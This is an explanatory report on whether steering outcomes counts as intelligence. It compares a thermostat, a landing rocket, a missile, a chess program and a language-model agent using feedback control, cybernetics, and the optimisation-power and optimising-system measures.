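# Control and Intelligence: Is Steering Outcomes Enough to Make a System Intelligent?

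## The question, the terms and the six systems to be judged

Control engineering is the design of machines, such as thermostats, autopilots and cruise control, that hold or reach a desired state without a person at the controls. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do. The two fields share a lot of mathematics, and both produce machines that bring about outcomes somebody has chosen. Most people would still call an autopilot control engineering and a chess program AI, but it is hard to say what the difference is.

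A rocket that lands itself is a good case to argue over. SpaceX lands the first stage of its Falcon 9, the large lower section, upright on Earth after launch. *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets* (Blackmore, 2017) describes what this takes. Engineers state landing precision as an ellipse on the ground within which the vehicle has a 99 percent probability of coming down. For Mars landings up to that time, the ellipse was kilometres long. The Falcon 9 stage has to land within about 10 metres of its aim point on a floating platform, or 30 metres at Cape Canaveral. High-altitude winds that regularly exceed 100 miles per hour widen the area where it could land, and engine burns narrow it again. The stage must also reach zero speed at exactly zero altitude. It crashes if it is still descending when it reaches the surface, but if it stops above the surface it starts to climb again, and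 the only option left is to cut the engines and let it fall. The onboard computer therefore has to calculate a path from the stage's current position to the target in a fraction of a second, and may have to do so several times if hardware fails.

With nobody flying it, the rocket stage lands on a small spot chosen in advance, out of an enormous number of places where it could have fallen. If intelligence is the power to steer the future toward chosen outcomes, the rocket seems to have some. Yet most people would call this engineering and wouldn't call the rocket intelligent. To decide between these views, we first need to know what the computer is doing.

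### How a controller works

Every system of this kind has a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The controller turns the sensor's measurements into commands meant to bring something to a desired state or keep it there. The actuator, such as a furnace or an engine, carries out the commands. In a rocket or missile, the guidance law is the rule the controller uses to compute steering commands from the measured state. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control textbook, treats this loop of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept of the field.

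Feedback means using measurements of the current result to correct the next action. A system without feedback runs in open loop, acting on commands fixed in advance.

Suppose a steady crosswind carries a descending vehicle sideways at 1 metre per second, and the descent takes 300 seconds. In open loop, with commands worked out for still air, the vehicle lands 300 metres from its target. If the vehicle instead measures its sideways distance from the planned path, x metres, and flies back toward the path at 0.1x metres per second, the distance changes at a rate of 1 − 0.1x metres per second. It grows more and more slowly and levels off at x = 10, where the correction cancels the wind. The vehicle then lands 10 metres from its target, and the designer didn't need to know how strong the wind would be.

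Making the response five times as strong reduces the remaining 10-metre error to 2 metres. Adding what engineers call integral action eliminates it. The controller also keeps a running total of the error and adds a correction proportional to that total. The total keeps growing while the vehicle is downwind of its target, and the vehicle settles only when this correction alone cancels the wind, with x at zero.

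The textbook chapter Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* works through a similar case with a car. One degree of throttle changes the speed by 10 mph, and a 1 percent uphill grade costs 5 mph. An open-loop cruise control sets the throttle to a tenth of the desired speed and ignores the speedometer. It holds 65 mph on the flat and drops to 60 on the hill. A feedback controller sets the throttle to ten times the gap between desired speed r and measured speed y. With a grade of w percent, the speed comes out as

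y = (100/101) r − (5/101) w

so the hill now costs about 0.05 mph, an improvement by a factor of 101. The price is a small permanent shortfall, since the car does 64.4 mph on the flat, and resetting the target slightly higher cures that. Feedback also covers for the designer's mistakes. If the engine responds 10 percent less than expected, the open-loop car runs 10 percent slow, while the car with feedback loses less than a tenth of a mile per hour.

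Responding more strongly to feedback can make errors grow. If the vehicle in the earlier crosswind example measures its position only every ten seconds and responds at 0.25 metres per second for every metre of error, it is 10 metres downwind after the first ten seconds. The correction carries it 5 metres upwind of the path. At the next three measurements it is 17.5 metres downwind, 16 upwind and 34 downwind, and the swings keep growing. A loudspeaker system squeals for the same reason when the volume is too high. Much of control design involves making the response as strong as possible without causing these growing swings.

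All of this is subtraction, multiplication and a running total, which is probably why few people are tempted to call it intelligent. Some newer thermostats also learn from the occupants' comings and goings what temperature they will want and when. The Pearson chapter, almost in passing, calls learning the desired temperature an example of artificial intelligence or machine learning, but does not say this of holding the temperature once it is set.

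### Intelligence as prediction and steering

The rocket puzzle matters because of an account of intelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers best known for arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) defines intelligence by the work it does, which it divides into prediction and steering. Prediction is anticipating what will happen, and steering is acting so that outcomes ranked higher by some preference become more likely. Their online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, gives their reasons for this definition.

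Yudkowsky and Soares begin with engines. A physicist explaining the word "engine" might point to a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel, and then to a rock as something that is not an engine. If pressed for a definition, the physicist would say that an engine turns non-mechanical energy into motion. The definition leaves out an engine's internal workings because those of hamster muscle and an electric motor have almost nothing in common. Yudkowsky and Soares want to define "intelligence" the same way, by what a system does, whatever it is made of.

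They treat prediction and steering as two kinds of work because prediction has a single standard of success and steering does not. Scoring a forecaster by the probability it gave to whatever then happened would reward overconfidence. For an event that happens eight times in ten, a forecaster who honestly reports 80 and 20 percent would score 0.68 on average, while one who always claims certainty that it will happen would score 0.8. (The supplement gives 0.64 for the honest forecaster, which leaves out the cases where the 20 percent comes true.) If the score is instead the logarithm of the probability, a forecaster who reports q scores 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q) on average, which is highest at the honest report, q = 0.8. The logarithm is also the only rule favouring honest reports that gives the same total whether "blue and dry" is scored as one question or as two. Because there is one good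 way to keep score and one reality to check against, good predictors with the same information come to agree. For example, any competent system that forecasts the view from a window will expect a blue, grey or black sky, not a plaid one.

Skill at steering leaves the destination open. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled, and more skill would not make them want the same outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction between prediction and steering with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. They take it to say, roughly, that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as though it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, a scale of how much each outcome is worth. The probabilities can be checked against the facts, but the utility function can be anything. (Strictly, that theorem takes the probabilities as given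 and supplies only the utility function; Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 supplies both.) Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that real systems have separate modules for prediction and steering. Good prediction often takes experiments, and planning them is already steering.

Their own example of a narrow steerer is Stockfish, a chess program that brings the board to checkmate more reliably than any human can and does nothing else. This example makes it hard to exclude the rocket. The landing computer predicts where a given burn would take the stage and selects a path that ends on the pad. It also has the free parameter, since the same kind of stage lands at Cape Canaveral on one flight and on a platform at sea on another. The rocket may have very little intelligence, which the engine comparison allows, since a tiny motor is still an engine. But the account sets no threshold below which a system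 stops being intelligent, so the rocket would still count.

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not mind. They accept that people define "intelligence" differently in other contexts, and they add that "Words are just words." In a companion piece, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they say they took the easy route of applying the label to capabilities rather than to the internal processes behind them. They also argue there that people can be in danger without having a precise definition, just as they can burn in a forest fire without understanding combustion. This is reasonable for their purpose, because they are worried about machines that outperform people at everything. Whether a thermostat counts as intelligent doesn't affect that worry, but it matters to someone who has to decide whether a particular guidance computer is AI.

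### Purposeful machines in 1943

Before AI existed as a field, scientists were already classifying machines by what they do, ignoring what is inside. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow did this in a short wartime paper that helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

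In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) define behaviour broadly as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then divide it step by step.

- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if it does not, as with a thrown object or a soaring bird.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal. By a goal they mean a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event.
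- Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify it along the way. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but too fast for any such correction.
- Feedback behaviour is predictive if it aims at where the goal will be. An amoeba just follows a source, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is going.

Prediction also has orders. The cat needs to predict only the mouse's path, which is first-order prediction. A person who throws a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the target and the stone, which is second-order prediction.

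Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not think that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement has no final condition to reach, and a gun can be fired at random as easily as at a target. They did call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful. By the same criteria, the landing rocket is active, purposeful, controlled by feedback and predictive. But they did not call such machines intelligent.

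In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) thought the 1943 definitions were far too broad. A perfectly static object "behaves" under them as long as other things move around it. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day counts as purposeful, because it has reached a definite correlation in time with another event, which is enough to meet the definition of a goal.

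Requiring feedback answers the case of the clock, because a stopped clock corrects nothing. Taylor had a harder case, a torpedo that a ship hauls in by a cable fixed to its nose. If something pushes the torpedo aside, the cable pulls it back into line and it hits the ship, so from a distance it looks much like a torpedo with a seeker. In their reply the same year, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener maintained that one must be able to recognise purpose from the act, without studying the structure of the thing that acts. But to tell the two torpedoes apart, an observer has to look for the cable or devise a better test than a sideways push. Any definition of intelligence based on outward performance alone has the same problem.

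### The six systems

The report applies every test to the same six systems. They range from one that almost nobody would call intelligent to one that almost everybody would at least call AI.

| System | Outcome it is built to reach | What it measures on the way | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided shell | Impact at a point the gunners chose | Nothing | Nothing |
| Thermostat | A room at the set temperature | Air temperature at one spot | Furnace on or off |
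| Landing rocket | Rest, upright, on a fixed site | Its own position and motion | Thrust and fins |
| Homing missile | Impact on a moving target | Where the target is relative to itself | Its direction of flight |
| Chess program | Checkmate | The position on the board | Its next move |
| Language-model agent | Whatever task the user describes | Text, such as files and the output of tools | Whatever its tools can reach |

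The shell is included as a baseline because all its aiming happens before it leaves the barrel. It can still be accurate. Blackmore explains that bullets and ballistic missiles can manage without wings because they are fast and have a high ballistic coefficient, which means that the air does little to slow them or push them off course. A landing rocket has to slow down, so it loses that protection, and it lacks the wings that let an airplane correct easily for wind.

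The thermostat is a simple one, set by hand. It switches the furnace on a little below the set temperature and off a little above it. It regulates the air temperature around its sensor, which may not be what the occupants care about. In an example from the Pearson chapter, a fire is roaring in the living room where the thermostat hangs, and someone in the study can be cold while the thermostat reads exactly 68°F.

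The rocket is the Falcon 9 stage. The homing missile, the closest modern relative of the 1943 torpedo, differs from the rocket mainly in that its target moves and may dodge. The chess program is Stockfish. Its whole environment is a board of 64 squares, with no wind or faulty sensors, but it has an opponent working against it.

A language-model agent is a program that uses tools over many steps to finish a task. It is built on a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text. A user might ask it to fix a software bug. The agent reads the code, changes a few lines, runs the tests and uses the failures to decide what to change next. This is feedback in the engineer's sense, as in the thermostat. A large difference is that a user states the agent's goal in a sentence, and the next user may ask for something unrelated.

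The 1943 scheme classes the shell in flight as passive because it is a thrown object. The other five systems all act on feedback toward some final condition, so the scheme can separate a furnace switch from a program that repairs software only by their order of prediction. Finer distinctions need other tests. The first tests cover how small a target the system hits (its optimisation power), how well it recovers when something disturbs it or changes what its actions do, and whether a goal explains its behaviour better than its mechanism does. The later ones cover what goes on inside the system, whether good control requires a model of the world, how the system does on other tasks and against rivals, and whether it meets engineering and legal definitions.

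## Measuring how small a target the system hits

The first test measures how few outcomes would have been as good as the one the system reached. Landing a rocket on a chosen patch of concrete takes much more steering than landing it somewhere in Florida, because the patch is a tiny share of the state. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) expressed this kind of share as a number, which he called optimisation power. He developed the idea the following month in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

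His first example is a car. A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no arrangement of them makes a vehicle of any kind. Even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner nearly always breaks it. The Corolla's designers therefore had to hit an extremely small target, even though it is not the best possible car.

### The formula

The calculation goes like this:

1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, by the system's own preference.
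2. Find the probability that an outcome at least as good as the achieved one would arise without the system's steering. If all outcomes are equally likely, this only takes counting.
3. Take the base-2 logarithm of that probability and drop the minus sign.

For an achieved outcome x,

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the baseline, the assumed spread of outcomes if the system did not steer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a system that gets the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the score is −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores zero. Every further bit halves the share of outcomes that would have been as good, and a one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits. Scores for independent achievements add up. A system that hits a one-in-four target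 and a separate one-in-eight target has hit a one-in-32 target, for 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

Someone has to supply the formula's preference ordering, set of possible outcomes and baseline. A preference chosen after the fact makes the score worthless. Any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has about one chance in a billion, so anyone who sees the result and declares it to have been the goal can claim 30 bits. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page, extends the worry to any system, since one can always say that it was aiming for exactly what happened. The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar objection in 2008, and Yudkowsky answered that an assumed preference has to predict outcomes before they happen. The preference ordering is easy to supply for machines that people build to a specification. A landing rocket ranks landing sites by their distance from the pad because its engineers designed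 it to.

A system can also score bits by luck. If it does nothing and one of the eight outcomes comes up at random, it scores 1.09 bits on average, so a single result of a bit or two is no sign of steering.

A higher score is not always evidence of steering. *Measuring Optimization Power* treats the score as a measure of how surprised an observer should be if no steering is going on, and therefore as evidence of steering. A reader pointed out that the observer must also consider how likely the outcome would be if an optimiser were at work. Suppose any real optimiser in some situation would reach at least 100 bits. Then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though it has less than one chance in a thousand of happening by accident.

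### Two landings on Mars

Mars landings are a good worked example because NASA publishes its landing ellipses. *Zeroing in on the Target* (2021), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives the Perseverance rover an ellipse of 7.7 by 6.6 kilometres. The ellipse for Mars Pathfinder, which landed in 1997, was 200 by 70 kilometres.

The area of an ellipse is π/4 times its length times its width. That makes about 11,000 square kilometres for Pathfinder and 40 for Perseverance. If the baseline is a landing anywhere in Pathfinder's ellipse with equal probability, then hitting Perseverance's ellipse is worth

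log₂(10,996 / 39.9) = log₂ 275 = 8.1 bits

Now take the whole surface of Mars as the baseline. A sphere with a radius of 3,390 kilometres has a surface of about 144 million square kilometres, and the same landing is worth

log₂(144,400,000 / 39.9) = 21.8 bits

The landing has not changed. The table adds a third baseline, the ellipse for the 1976 Viking landings, which measured 280 by 100 kilometres and had exactly twice the area of Pathfinder's.

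| Baseline | Bits for hitting Pathfinder's ellipse | Bits for hitting Perseverance's ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in Pathfinder's ellipse | 0 | 8.1 |
| Anywhere in Viking's ellipse | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| Anywhere on Mars | 13.7 | 21.8 |

The two landers' scores differ by 8.1 bits in every row. As long as the baseline spreads its probability evenly over a region that contains both ellipses, subtracting one score from the other cancels out the size of that region. The formula is therefore much more reliable for comparing two systems at the same job than for grading one system alone.

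The figure of 8.1 bits assumes that landings are spread evenly across Pathfinder's ellipse, which is not a very good assumption. Landing errors usually follow something like a bell curve, with the aim point the most likely place to land. If Pathfinder's ellipse holds 99 percent of such a curve, a Pathfinder-style landing has about a 1.7 percent chance of falling in a Perseverance-sized ellipse at its centre, and the gain is 5.9 bits.

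It is also unclear what should get credit for the 21.8 bits. Reaching the right part of Mars depends on the launch, the course through space, and the people on Earth who calculate corrections to that course. Most of this work is done before the controller takes over for the last few minutes of flight. JPL's *Landing Accuracy on Mars* (2012) provides a comparison that better isolates the controller's contribution. Better navigation between planets had already shrunk the landing ellipse by the time of the Phoenix lander in 2008. Curiosity used the same improvements and added guided entry, steering itself through the atmosphere with small rockets. Its ellipse had 7 percent of the area of Phoenix's, a difference of −log₂ 0.07, or 3.8 bits, most of which probably comes from the onboard steering.

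All these figures describe the region that a lander will probably hit. The formula can also be applied to an actual landing, by counting only the places at least as close to the aim point as the landing site. A lander that comes down 1 kilometre off then scores 25.5 bits against the whole of Mars, and one that comes down 100 metres off scores 32.1, even if the second was closer only because of the wind.

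### What would have happened without steering

The baseline is supposed to describe the world without the system's steering, but there are several ways to remove that steering. One could switch the controls off or feed them random commands. A car with its controls off stays parked, while a car given random commands soon hits something. The same driver can therefore get very different scores depending on which baseline is used.

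Using the switched-off system as the baseline gives an absurd answer for the landing rocket. A stage with dead engines never lands gently and upright on a pad, so the baseline probability of success is zero. Minus the logarithm of zero is infinity, which gives the rocket infinite optimisation power. A thermostat also gets an infinite score in a cold winter, because a house with its furnace off never gets to 68°F.

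The score depends just as much on which outcomes are counted as possible. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong imagined an agent that has to print a whole number and wants it to be as small as possible, so it prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, 0 is one of ten billion possible outcomes and scores 33 bits. With room for twenty digits, it scores 66 bits, although the agent has done nothing different and only has more ways to do badly. Likewise, if the time of touchdown matters, a lander that hits the right minute of the day earns up to another 10.5 bits.

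Armstrong also found a puzzle in comparing worlds with and without the system. A complete description of an outcome includes whether the system exists. If the system always achieves the second-best outcome, then the system and the worst outcome never occur together. The baseline must still include that outcome, so someone has to decide which world without the system counts as otherwise the same. This is fairly easy for a computer in a rocket, because engineers can imagine removing it. It is much harder for natural selection or an economy, where no boundary separates the part that steers from everything else.

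Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued over whether the score is then a fact about the system at all. One compared getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert. The same person with the same wish would show much more optimisation power in the desert, so the score depends heavily on the surroundings. A baseline fitted to each place might fix this, but that requires knowing how likely a taco is there when nobody is trying to get one. The reader concluded that finding this default distribution "is the entire problem, basically."

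Another objection was that a system seems to optimise less as an observer learns more about how it works, until an observer who understands it completely is never surprised by it. The reply was that surprise should be measured by how unlikely the outcome would be if no optimiser were present, even when the observer knows there is one. This answers the objection, but it requires agreement on what the world would be like without the optimiser, which brings back the original difficulty.

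### High scores for trivial work

The formula also has no term for effort. Tim Tyler, commenting on the first post, argued that if one ignores the number of attempts, the time and the equipment, the best method is usually exhaustive search, trying every possibility and keeping the best. If a safe has a million combinations, a thief who tries them all and a thief who works out the code by listening to the lock both score 20 bits for opening it.

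A defender of the formula answered Tyler's complaint in the discussion under Armstrong's post *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), arguing that limits on time and memory affect what a system achieves. A thief who is still searching when the police arrive scores nothing. This is correct when there is a deadline, but if the owner is away for a year, both thieves have time to finish and the formula still gives them the same score.

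Shane Legg, later a founder of the AI company DeepMind, objected that the size of a target is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. A simple program can find the best point in a huge space if every other point slopes toward it. A much larger target may be practically impossible to find in a smaller space that has no such structure, or a misleading one. Another commenter suggested converting the hard space into an easy one before comparing them. Legg replied that sorting all the points from best to worst would do this, but that anyone who had sorted them would already have solved the problem.

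In an example from Phil Goetz, a program has to choose a list of numbers as close to zero as possible. Suppose the list has 100 entries and each can be any whole number from −1,000 to 1,000. A program that outputs 100 zeros picks the single best of 2,001¹⁰⁰ possible lists, for a score of 1,097 bits. With 200 entries, it would score twice as much. The program is trivial to write, but its 100-entry score is about fifty times what Perseverance gets for landing in its target ellipse out of the whole surface of Mars.

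A reader of Armstrong's post made a similar comparison with two puzzles. In one, the solver gets numbers x and z and has to find y such that x + y = z, which takes one subtraction. In the other, the solver has to make a logical formula true by choosing which of its variables are true and which are false. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method solves every case of the second puzzle. But if each puzzle has one correct answer among 2⁴⁰ possibilities, solving either one scores 40 bits.

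Yudkowsky accepted most of this and said that people were confusing three things: how much effort a problem seems to take, how much optimisation power a solution shows and how much intelligence went into it. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did their work once and could then win as many games as they liked without further work. He thought the fair comparison was between Kasparov and Deep Blue, not between Kasparov's effort and the programmers', and he called Deep Blue the stronger optimiser of the two. A programmer much better than any human might find Deep Blue trivial to write, but the program would play just as well.

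Legg was not satisfied, because Yudkowsky had introduced the number to quantify the power of a mind. A very high score should therefore indicate a powerful mind, and in examples like Goetz's it plainly does not. Legg seems right. Under Yudkowsky's distinction, the formula can still measure how unusual an outcome is, but a high score is no longer a sign of intelligence.

The same exchange helps explain why a rocket landing looks like engineering. *Measuring Optimization Power* says that people judging a solution give little credit for the parts that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find those parts hard. It also says that they count a computer program as one achievement, no matter how many problems it goes on to solve. Engineers worked hard to find a way to compute a landing path quickly enough, and each flight reuses it. Crediting the engineers with the whole achievement leaves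 almost no credit for the computer, while comparing the landing with an unsteered fall gives the computer a great deal.

### Attempts to repair the measure

In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong also objected that bits measure how hard a solution is to find by chance, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution ten thousand bits less likely than the best human one but only very slightly better, and he saw no reason to fear such an AI. One reply was that the small improvement is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions have at least 99 percent of the possible value, one bit is enough to reach that level, and the next hundred bits can add only the remaining 1 percent at most.

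That reply doesn't help when the result is uncertain. In Armstrong's argument, the eight equally likely outcomes have values from 0 to 7. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the fourth-best scores 1, so a fifty-fifty chance of either averages 2 bits, the same as getting the second-best for certain. If the value of the best outcome rises to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far better than the certain second-best. If the value of the second-best then rises to just under ten trillion, the gamble is worth about half as much as the sure thing. The bits stay the same in every case because the ranking of the outcomes does, so no score that depends only on the ranking can compare gambles properly.

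The obvious fix is to use a utility function instead of a ranking, but a utility function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a good measure must not depend on them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that Alex Altair ran into this problem when he tried to define optimisation power by how fast utility changes.

The post's own attempt measures all values from the worst outcome, then calculates what share of the baseline's average value comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 5 and 10, the best one supplies 10/15 of the value and so scores log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. If we add a disaster worth minus a million that has no chance of happening, all three real outcomes are worth about a million when measured from it, and the best supplies only a third of the total, for 1.58 bits. Adding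 an impossible outcome should not change the score. On the post's definition, this addition returns the score to Yudkowsky's original number, rather than pushing it as low as one likes, as the post claims. The second-best of three outcomes also scores zero however close it is to the best, although this case motivated the repair.

John Wentworth instead converted utilities into probabilities, so that each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. Maximising utility then means making the outcome's description as short as possible, in a code that gives more probable outcomes shorter descriptions. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so the number of bits depends on the unit chosen, and measuring utility in cents rather than dollars gives a hundred times as many.

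A follow-up in August 2023 set out what a measure based on utility should satisfy:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
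- The score of a gamble between two actions is the average of their scores, weighted by probability.

Yudkowsky's original measure meets the second, third and last conditions and fails the others. Suppose a crash is worth 0, an off-centre landing 3 and a perfect landing 4, with all three equally likely at baseline. A controller that always lands off-centre has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A controller that lands perfectly half the time and crashes the other half scores higher, at 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is only 2.

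A measure can meet all six conditions only if it is expected utility, rescaled so that the baseline scores zero and the unit is some agreed difference in utility. For example, utility could be minus the distance from the target, with an average miss of 50 kilometres at baseline and 2 kilometres with steering. If the unit is the difference between a 100-kilometre miss and a perfect hit, the score is 48/100, or 0.48, which adds no information to the two averages. Such a measure conflicts with the follow-up's seventh requirement, an informal one, that the measure be interesting and not weird. The result is therefore strong evidence against finding a measure that meets all seven, but not a strict proof that none exists. One commenter also doubted the fifth condition, since getting away with a robbery may be harder than getting a menial job and still pay less.

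Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the rule about averages. His measure looks at every spread of outcomes whose expected utility is at least as high as the one achieved, and finds the one that differs least from the baseline. The difference between the two, in bits, is the score. If p is the baseline and q the other spread, the difference is the sum of p log₂(p/q) over all outcomes. A system therefore gets no credit for changes to the world that didn't help it. If a landing succeeds half the time without steering and nine times in ten with it, the score is

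0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.74 bits

With a 99 percent success rate, the measure is 2.3 bits, and with a perfect record it is infinite. A mirror-image formula covers actions that make things worse. The measure meets the first five conditions and handles gambles sensibly, but it still takes the baseline as given. For a rocket, the baseline is how it would have fallen without its computer, and neither this measure nor the other repairs provide a way to work that out.

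### Scoring the six systems

The next table scores all six systems against a wide baseline, which is close to blind chance, and a strong baseline, which is a competent alternative. The figures for each system's performance are illustrative round numbers.

| System and result | Bits against a wide baseline | Bits against a strong baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided shell lands within 50 m of its target | 17.3, if the gun could have hit anywhere within 20 km of that target | 0, if the gun is already aimed |
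| Thermostat keeps a room within 1 degree | 5, if the room could be anywhere in a 64-degree range | 1, if a person at the switch manages it half the time |
| Rocket lands within 10 m | 19.9, if it could have fallen anywhere within 10 km | 3.2, if an older controller gets within 30 m |
| Missile passes within 5 m of its target | 13.3, if it could have passed anywhere within 500 m | 1, if an older missile gets this close half the time |
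| Chess program wins | 196, if it had to find the one good move out of 30, forty times | 1, if a rival program wins half the time |
| Language-model agent repairs a program with 50 characters | 328, if it typed at random on a 95-character keyboard | 2, if a programmer's first try works one time in four |

In the wide column, the shell scores higher than the homing missile, although the shell does nothing after it leaves the barrel. The thermostat comes last, but only because it is scored on a single moment. If each of 100 winter days counts as a separate success, and the days are independent, it scores 500 bits and comes first. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley gains bits in the same way. In the strong column, every score is between 0 and 3.2 bits, and the rocket scores higher than the language-model agent.

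An engineer can therefore use the test to compare how precisely two rockets land, provided both scores use the same baseline, but not to determine whether either rocket is intelligent, because no number of bits separates the thermostat from the chess program under every reasonable baseline. When Hanson asked how optimisation power differed from wealth or political power, Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* that he did not equate intelligence with "some number of bits of raw optimization power in an arbitrary domain." His definition also includes how efficiently a system gets its results and in how many different domains it can do so.

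## Disturbing the system and changing what its actions do

Optimisation power depends only on where a system ends up, which is why an unguided shell scored higher than a homing missile. The obvious remedy is to disturb the system while it is running. A gust of wind changes where the shell lands because the shell can't correct its course, whereas the missile turns back toward its target.

A judge can disturb the system or put something in its way, and see whether it still reaches the target. The judge can also change what the system's actions do, for example by wiring the thermostat to a cooler instead of a furnace, and see whether the system starts to act differently.

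### Filings, Romeo and the frog

The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), used obstacles to tell minds from mechanisms. Iron filings near a magnet fly straight to it, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card forever and never move around its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if there is a wall between them, he soon climbs it or finds another route. The filings follow a fixed path that reaches the magnet or not depending on accidents, while Romeo changes his path as much as he needs to reach a fixed end. James took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the mark of mentality.

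Another of his comparisons helps explain why an obstacle is a harder test than a push. Air bubbles rising through a pail of water get stuck if someone holds an upside-down jar full of water over them. A frog in the same position bumps into the glass and explores until it goes back down and comes out under the rim. The frog has to move away from the air for a while in order to reach it. A simple feedback controller never does this, because every command it gives is meant to reduce the current error. It can recover from a push, since the direct way back is still open, but it gets stuck behind anything it would have to go around.

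But a simple mechanism may be able to pass James's test. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Two earlier writers, Pflüger and Lewes, argued that mere machinery could not do this. They compared a machine to a double-barrelled shotgun, in which pulling one trigger doesn't fire the other barrel when the first is empty. James reported the argument without endorsing it. It is weak, because a sensor and a switch are enough to make a circuit try the left leg whenever the irritation continues.

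A missile that always flies straight at its target behaves much like the iron filings. It follows a target that turns, but it crashes into any hill in between. A thermostat whose furnace has run out of fuel keeps the switch on. The landing rocket does better, because its computer can work out a new path after a hardware failure, but it can only avoid obstacles that are in its data. Stockfish passes easily as long as the obstacles are on the chessboard. If the opponent blocks one route to checkmate, Stockfish looks for another, and it will give up its queen if that leads to mate.

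### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the AI researcher Alex Flint defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from any state in a large set (its basin of attraction) toward a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it along the way. Flint counts everything involved as part of the system, so a building crew, its materials and its site together form a system that tends toward a finished house. If someone removes a few walls at night, the crew puts them back the next day.

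One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

which makes (x² − 2)² a little smaller each time. If someone overwrites x with 5 while the program is running, it carries on from 5 and still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

The basin excludes some values of x, though Flint treats every possible value as part of it. Overwriting x with −1 sends the program to −1.414, whose square is also 2. Overwriting it with 30 makes each correction overshoot by more than the last, so the numbers grow without limit. Any value above 0 and below about 15.9 still leads to 1.414. A judge who tried only small disturbances would miss most of this, so the experiment has to include large ones.

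A ball in a valley is an optimising system because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone moves it on the way down. A satellite drifting in orbit is not, because a nudge leaves it in a slightly different orbit with no tendency to return. These classifications depend on which target is chosen. Thin air slows a satellite in low orbit until it falls, so if the target is falling back to Earth, the satellite behaves like the ball. A satellite with thrusters and a controller that holds it in its orbit also meets the definition, with that orbit as the target.

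Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, a ball on its own stops there, while a good enough robot lifts it over. The barrier plays the same role as James's card, but Flint sees only a difference of degree, with a series of systems between the ball alone and the ball with a robot. The robot also adds weaknesses. Cutting a wire or changing one bit of its memory can disable it, whereas hardly any change that small will stop a ball from rolling downhill.

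Flint proposes three measures for comparing such systems:

- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car copes if someone moves it to another spot on the road, but not if someone scrambles critical parts of its software.
- Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that does the optimising and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides clearly, and a growing tree does not.
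- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target and leave it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells makes the robot take the vase somewhere else. To give the ball a new target, someone would have to reshape the valley.

The landing rocket resembles the robot on all three measures. It corrects for gusts and for errors in position and speed until it lacks the fuel or thrust to do so, which marks the edge of its basin. An engineer can identify the computer that steers and the stage it steers. Changing the stored landing coordinates sends the stage to a platform at sea instead of Cape Canaveral. The thermostat has the same profile on a smaller scale, since turning its dial changes its target.

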